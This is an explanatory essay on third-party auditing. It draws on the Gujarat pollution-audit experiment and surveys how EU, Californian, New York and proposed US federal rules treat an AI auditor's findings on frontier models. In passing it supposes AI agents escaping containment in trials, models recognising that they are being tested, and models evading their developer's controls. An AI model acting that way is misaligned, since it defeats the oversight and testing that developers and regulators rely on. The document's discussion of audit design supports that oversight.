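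Inspectors disagree about how much they should try to help. *To inspect, to motivate or to do both* reports interviews with Danish animal welfare inspectors, who differed over their role and tasks. Those who put the rule of law first want to treat all offenders equally, but a dialogue with the farmer may do more to improve the animals' future care. *Implementing regulatory policy*, a study of British Trading Standards inspectors, found that they compromised by supporting small businesses, as their managers and local authorities wanted, while continuing their traditional enforcement work.

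Officials can therefore be helpful and still keep their legal power. But a pleasant audit that raises compliance on paper is worthless if its findings are false.

### Auditors chosen by the polluter

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested whether such findings were true, working with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. In the part of the scheme they studied, the plant hires a certified private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and recommends improvements. The report goes to both the plant and the regulator.

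A report that shows a violation can lead the regulator to fine or close the plant. The threat was real, since among the plants in the study that submitted audits, about a quarter had received a citation in the year before the study began, and about a tenth had lost their electricity or water at least once. In the terms used for AI auditors, the audit firm made findings and recommendations, and the regulator could turn the findings into prescriptions.

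Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the scheme had some safeguards. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have taken all the required readings for the fee they received. The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's staff looked at most of them only as a formality.

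To find out how unreliable the audits were, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The legal limit for one of these pollutants, suspended particulate matter (fine dust from a boiler's chimney), is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and put 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

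A cluster just below a legal limit doesn't prove fraud. Plants might save money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires, or the industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit where most plants already were. In either case the true readings would cluster just below the limit too, but the colleges' readings were widely scattered.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting a client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. So some of the false readings probably came from neglect, like QinetiQ's signature on reports it hadn't read.

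### Changing who chose and paid

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the ordinary system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
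- The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year, when the colleges rechecked plants in both groups.

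| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Plants just below the particulate limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Plants just below the particulate limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

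False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. Auditors under the new system still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the rechecks found.

Most of the evidence suggests that audit firms working under both systems knew how to do an honest audit and did one when they had a financial reason to, so the new system probably did not work by attracting more honest auditors. There were nine such firms in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. When the researchers compared these firms' readings directly with the rechecks, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out chance.

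The new system also reduced pollution at the plants. When the researchers measured it about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them remained over the limit. These plants were the most likely to be punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or disconnected the plant's supply in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. The plants seem to have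 responded more to the likely penalty than to the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the effect to about 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons not to cap them, since the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very high. But the fall in false reports is more certain than the size of the fall in pollution.

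The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### The law, the fee and the manner

Three things could have distorted the auditors' findings in Gujarat: the legal consequences of a bad report, the plant's control over the auditor's job and fee, and a friendly working relationship between plant and auditor. The experiment provides different evidence about each.

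The legal consequences were the same under both systems, and a plant under either could lose its electricity because of what an auditor wrote. Auditors under the new system were still far more truthful, which is strong evidence that auditors can report accurately to a regulator that has the power to punish. It doesn't show that the penalties were harmless under the old system. Testing that would have required a third group of plants whose reports went to nobody with power over them. The penalties probably gave plants a motive to want false readings, since a plant has little reason to pay for a clean report if a bad one carries no penalty. It would also be odd for so many invented readings to fall just inside a legal limit if exceeding it had no consequences.

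The experiment removed the plant's control over the auditor, but it also raised the fee, introduced rechecks and later rewarded accuracy. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the plant, or that this reform alone is enough. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any single part would have had much effect alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't do it.

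Weaker evidence, which doesn't come from random comparisons, suggests that checking and rewards for accuracy mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had a recheck at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system.

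The third possible cause, a cooperative manner, remains untested because nobody recorded whether the auditors were friendly, discussed their readings with the plant's managers or softened their wording. Auditors under both systems had to recommend improvements, so the duty to advise a plant did not stop them from becoming more truthful about it. This is only weak evidence about laws that forbid auditors to advise their clients, because the researchers never compared auditors who gave advice with those who did not.

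Researchers could test directly whether cooperation makes auditors understate pollution. They could assign all the auditors at random, tell half of them to go through their draft findings with the plant's managers, and check both halves' reports against unannounced rechecks. If the first half understated pollution more, cooperation would be the cause. The Danish evidence of capture is a good reason to run such a test before assuming that cooperation is harmless.

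### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat results carry over to AI only in part, because the reform depended on checking auditors' readings. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. AI auditors have few measures that can be checked this way, and even the simplest are noisy. Suppose an agent breaks out in 2% of attempts and two honest auditors each run 50 independent trials. There is about a 46% chance that exactly one of them will see no breakouts, so a bonus for agreeing with the recheck would mostly reward luck. With 299 trials each, the chance of this disagreement falls to about 0.5%, but more trials can't show whether the test environment was realistic.

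A second auditor could still recheck the factual parts of an audit. They can confirm that the developer ran 299 trials and didn't delete any failures, or notice a miscounted survey answer like the one in Anthropic's risk report.

Surprise is harder to arrange. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. The colleges' unannounced visits made this more difficult. An auditor can test an AI model without warning the developer, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

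A safety case also contains claims about how well a company manages risk, which are harder to measure than smoke emissions. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) discusses rules that make firms write their own safety plans, including the offshore safety cases Britain introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators find it difficult to judge "good management" across very different firms, and a firm can do the minimum or treat the plan as a formality. In one group of American programmes, required planning was associated with a 30% cut in toxic emissions, but the difference had disappeared after six years. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that its effects might weaken, for example if the people rechecking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

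Random assignment also needs a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. The engineering colleges that did the rechecks held a different class of licence and never competed with those firms for plants. Only a few organisations can currently audit a leading AI developer in depth, so they would have to recheck one another, and each would have a reason to be lenient with a rival that might later review its own work.

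A regulator also cannot simply license more people. New Zealand let poorly trained consultants certify that buildings met its code. May calls this a key source of the crisis that followed, in which water damaged some 20,000 homes and hundreds of apartment buildings.

Frequent reassignment would waste much of the existing skill. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. At an AI developer, a new team every year would spend much of that year learning how the company works, but a team that stayed for five years would have more time to become friends with the staff.

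The central pool might change less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because METR and Transluce already take no payment from the developers that have let them in. But they depend on those developers for access. A pollution auditor at a chimney can take a sample, while an AI auditor can't examine an unreleased model or an internal record until the developer provides it. Compulsory assignment, the other part of the Gujarat reform, addresses this if the developer must also hand over what the assigned auditor needs.

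Finally, the researchers could see the suspicious cluster below the particulate limit because they had readings from many plants. A handful of AI developers publish a few safety cases a year. If one of them reported a break-out rate of 0.9% against a legal limit of 1%, the regulator would have too few similar reports to tell whether the figure was suspicious, and would have to recheck the claim itself.

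## What laws and bills do with an AI auditor's finding

In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity based on a private auditor's report. No AI auditor has that much influence yet. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and New York do not automatically stop a developer from releasing a leading model when an outside auditor finds its safety case weak. Several proposals in Congress would give such findings more force, but none is law.

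### The law in force

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. Developers can sign a code of practice as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already fully assessed, or safer. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty.

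The developer picks these evaluators and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, along with any available evaluator reports, as far as confidentiality allows. A negative evaluation has no automatic effect, and the developer can respond to it in its own report.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may "request" that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are prescriptions, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine and can challenge the fine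 in the EU's Court of Justice.

American states have asked for less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows this approach. The largest developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so a developer can lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved.

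An auditor's finding could still matter in California. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if it promises there to get an outside evaluation, skipping the evaluation breaks the law. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a finding that contradicts a public claim could become evidence in a lawsuit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the developer can defend itself in court. The weakness is that a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

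New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar and doesn't require an outside audit either. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The White House has obtained a promise of audits without a law. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the White House accord by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep this promise by signing a contract with an auditor by December 31, even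 if no audit had begun.

More than a dozen advocacy groups had already told the Senate that such promises were not enough. In a joint letter, they asked for mandatory, independent audits, with the government setting the safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

### How a finding would travel under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details what would happen to a finding. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. One of the Democrats, Lori Trahan, has since put forward a revised version. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revision still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the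 July text would have overridden state rules on auditing AI developers. The details below are from the July text.

The bill has two kinds of audit. In the simpler one, a large developer hires a third party every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The more demanding audit applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. Under the bill, the IVO would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In Riskin's terms this is a very broad question. An auditor can calculate whether 50 clean trials support a claim of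 1%, but not whether better medicines outweigh a small chance of disaster. Two honest IVOs could therefore disagree, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

The IVO would report at least every six months. Its findings would then follow a fixed timetable:

- On day 0, the Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time. It lists any deficiencies and recommends corrective actions.
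- By day 14, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO signs an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes the report, with redactions.

The developer would make the redactions, but the Under Secretary could inspect the redacted text and decide whether the developer had removed too much. This differs from METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

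The bill doesn't give the developer a chance to correct the report before the regulator reads it. This makes quiet bargaining over the wording harder, but factual mistakes would also reach the regulator uncorrected. An IVO could send the developer and the regulator a first version and later publish a corrected one, as METR did.

A developer that withholds access, misses a deadline or misrepresents something in its reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. IAPP's *A view from DC*, written about an earlier draft, notes that the state laws instead cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million. But the text sets no penalty for turning down a recommendation. A developer could write "We do not intend to do this", and the IVO would sign an opinion that the response was inadequate. That opinion might embarrass the developer considerably, but in the terms used here the IVO has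 still only made a recommendation.

The bill is not entirely consistent about whether corrective actions are binding. It calls them "recommended" in the section on reports, but an applicant for a licence must describe its procedure for "prescribing" them. The Under Secretary would also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules could turn some recommendations into orders, so they might matter more than the statute.

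The process would be faster for a finding of immediate danger. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Violating the order costs up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

The developer can contest such an order, though mostly after it has taken effect. It has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Until the Secretary issues a final order, the courts can hear only constitutional objections. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed, but a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

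### The other three proposals

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In their statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also propose civil penalties and promise due process. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

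Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act would use private verification organisations.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would restrict the government the most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they evaluate, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage,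 or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove its case to a court.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He also fears that passing the bill would prevent stronger regulation. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had been advocating openly since June. It conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

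Hashim's worry about limiting the government's power to act also applies to the July FRONTIER text. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who evaluates | Who receives the finding | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Evaluators the developer picks | Developer; AI Office, within limits of confidentiality | Nothing automatic |
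| EU Commission's own evaluation | In force | Commission or experts it appoints | Commission | Required changes, withdrawal, fines |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No outside audit required | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Penalties for false statements or a broken framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from January 2027 | No outside audit required | As in California | Similar penalties |
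| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor the company hires | Not fixed by law | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill, since revised | Licensed IVO the developer hires | Commerce and developer together; later the public | Written reply; emergency order if risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private verification organisations | Commerce | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Commerce | Blocked release, penalties |
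| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Registered evaluators | Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Government may ask a court to block the model |

### One adverse finding, four outcomes

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that a risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Suppose another auditor writes of another developer, "The report does not adequately support its conclusion." The auditor proposes nothing and cannot order anything.

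In a voluntary review, the developer can improve the report, dispute the finding or do nothing. If the auditor is free to publish, customers and journalists may react, but the finding has no legal consequences.

Under a duty to disclose, the developer cannot keep the finding private. The FRONTIER timetable would give it to the regulator on day 0 and to the public a month later, while the developer went on selling the model. But the finding might not count as a deficiency. An IVO has to judge whether the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and METR thought the risk in Anthropic's case was very low. An IVO in METR's position could report that the risk was acceptable and mention the poor argument only in its general assessment. If Congress wants regulators to hear about bad arguments for true conclusions, it should require auditors to report on the argument separately.

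In a licensing system, an auditor's finding could stop a model's release. Suppose a regulator approves a model only if an auditor finds that the safety case supports its conclusion. If the auditor finds that it doesn't, the developer can't release the model until somebody changes the evidence, the claim or the finding. The auditor has only described a document, but the law prohibits the release because of that description. An auditor who knew this would be deciding on the release when she chose how to word her conclusion.

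The rule could also let the regulator weigh the finding against other evidence. The regulator might still approve the model because its own tests were reassuring or because the gap concerned a minor risk. The finding would then resemble a custody mediator's recommendation, which influences the judge but which the judge can reject. Whether an evaluation works as a prescription therefore depends on whether someone with authority can still decide otherwise. In practice, a regulator with a small staff may follow every finding it receives, which would give the auditor a power that Congress never meant it to have.

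A court order is the hardest outcome to reach from a finding that a safety claim is unsupported. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that the model poses an imminent risk, and this finding doesn't show that. In the earlier example, the developer's agent had no escapes in 50 trials. That is too few trials to prove that the agent escapes in fewer than 1% of attempts, so the developer would fail if it had to prove that. A government that had to prove the agent is dangerous would also fail, since the trials are, if anything, mild evidence that it isn't.

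The FRONTIER Act's threshold is probably somewhat lower. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", so arguably the risk has to exist now but the harm can be further off. The Secretary would still need evidence of a real risk, not just of a gap in the developer's argument. The finding could be a reason to look for that evidence, since the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

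So a finding that a safety case is unsupported has the most force where the developer bears the burden of proof, and little where the government bears it. Who bears the burden matters more than how severe the penalties are. Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can lead to prison, yet a developer with a badly argued report might have less to fear from the Act than from a licensing office that could only delay approval.

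How a law treats an unfinished audit can reverse the burden. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that required a government evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The evaluators couldn't block a release even if they finished. Under such a rule, an overworked evaluator's silence has the same effect as approval, much as QinetiQ's silence did at the Nimrod meetings. If the release has to wait instead, the developer loses money, perhaps for months, because of the evaluator's staffing, and will reasonably complain. The Institute also suggested that with only about five leading developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

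### What developers would tell their auditors

When Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure in 2025, METR had no duty to tell a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would create roughly that duty, because an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to certify that its report leaves out nothing material. An engineer therefore could not tell the IVO in confidence about a serious flaw.

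The bill includes compulsory access to make up for this. Developers must hand over unredacted records and make staff available when the IVO asks, and refusing could cost them $1 million a day. This is much better access than any AI auditor now has by right, but it works best for things the auditor already knows to ask for. The most useful remark in an interview is often one that nobody requested, such as "We never ran that test on the final version." A developer can meet every formal request and still train its staff to answer only the questions they are asked.

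Developers could also adjust earlier in the process. They might ask lawyers to attend interviews, or write down fewer of their doubts. They might hire a private consultant to find problems before the official auditor arrives, which would be good if they then fixed the problems but bad if they only learned to hide them. Where the audit compares a company with its own framework, as the FRONTIER Act's simpler audit does, the company might write a vague framework because it is easier to comply with than a precise one.

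These are predictions, since no AI developer has yet gone through such an audit. The Gujarat results give some reason for optimism about auditors' honesty but less about the candour of developers' staff, because auditors can measure smoke without staff explaining what they did.

American aviation partly addresses this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report their own accidental violation to a NASA-run system within ten days. The July FRONTIER text has no similar protection for a developer that volunteers a mistake to its IVO. Adding one would weaken deterrence a little, and lawmakers would have to exclude deliberate misconduct, but it would give engineers a reason to disclose that a test was never run.

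### Keeping advice apart from the verdict

Older kinds of auditing have rules about giving advice because auditors tend to approve of their own advice. An accountant who designs a client's bookkeeping system will find it awkward to report a year later that it doesn't work. The rules differ a good deal in how much advice they forbid.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the other services that an auditor can sell to a public company it audits. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Under section 201, an auditor can't keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. It can provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them first.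 The Act still allows an auditor to point out a weakness in the company's controls and discuss it.

A stricter international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers bodies that certify how organisations manage things like quality, security and, more recently, AI. These bodies may not offer consultancy on management systems to anyone. When their auditors find a failure to meet a requirement, they must explain the evidence to the client without suggesting the cause or the solution. They can share general information, such as what a requirement means or what good practice looks like, as long as they don't tailor a solution to the client.

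The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for identifying people by their faces. Most of the rules for these systems don't apply yet, and general-purpose models don't go through notified bodies at all. A notified body must be independent of the developer and of its competitors. It can't help design, develop or market high-risk systems, or do consultancy that might compromise its judgement. The developer may choose its notified body, but where the law requires a certificate, the developer can't lawfully sell the system without one. The body must give reasons if it restricts or withdraws a certificate, and the developer must have a way to appeal. Because a notified body's finding has a direct legal effect, there is good reason for the strict rules on consultancy.

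These rules differ in what an auditor could say about the 50 trials. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, she could report that 50 trials don't meet a requirement for adequate evidence and explain in general terms how the number of trials affects the confidence bound, but she shouldn't tell the developer to run another 249. If a financial auditor's rules applied to AI, she could give that advice, but her firm couldn't take a contract to build the test environment.

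Forbidding the remark about 249 trials seems excessive, since the remark is only arithmetic. But it seems right to forbid the contract, because if her firm built the environment, she would have a financial reason to call it realistic, and an outsider would find that judgement hard to check.

Strict rules may prevent the person who understands a problem best from suggesting a solution. A bookkeeping client can hire another accountant, but few people outside the AI developers know how to build a test that a capable model won't recognise, and many of them work for the organisations that do the auditing. A rule like ISO's could leave a developer with an accurate description of a dangerous flaw and nobody competent to help fix it. Brundage and colleagues evidently didn't want to go that far, since they say an audit report should include recommendations.

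The FRONTIER Act would do the opposite of the ISO standard and make advice part of the auditor's job. Its July text would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have their catastrophic risks under control. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises the power to revoke licences when a verifier's work fails in practice. That power would matter a great deal because the bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

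This rule gives an IVO a good reason to speak up, which QinetiQ lacked, but also a reason to recommend every corrective action it can think of. An IVO that lists 40 is more likely to have named the right one if a model later fails, but the developer has to guess which five matter. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and say which ones their finding depends on.

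The bill also has the IVO judge whether the developer's response to its recommendations is adequate. If the developer did exactly what the IVO suggested, the IVO could find the response inadequate only by admitting that its own idea was poor. The other rules try to prevent this same conflict. The July text already contains a possible way to avoid it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of how a developer has carried out corrective actions, and she could assign it to a different IVO whenever the first one suggested the fix.
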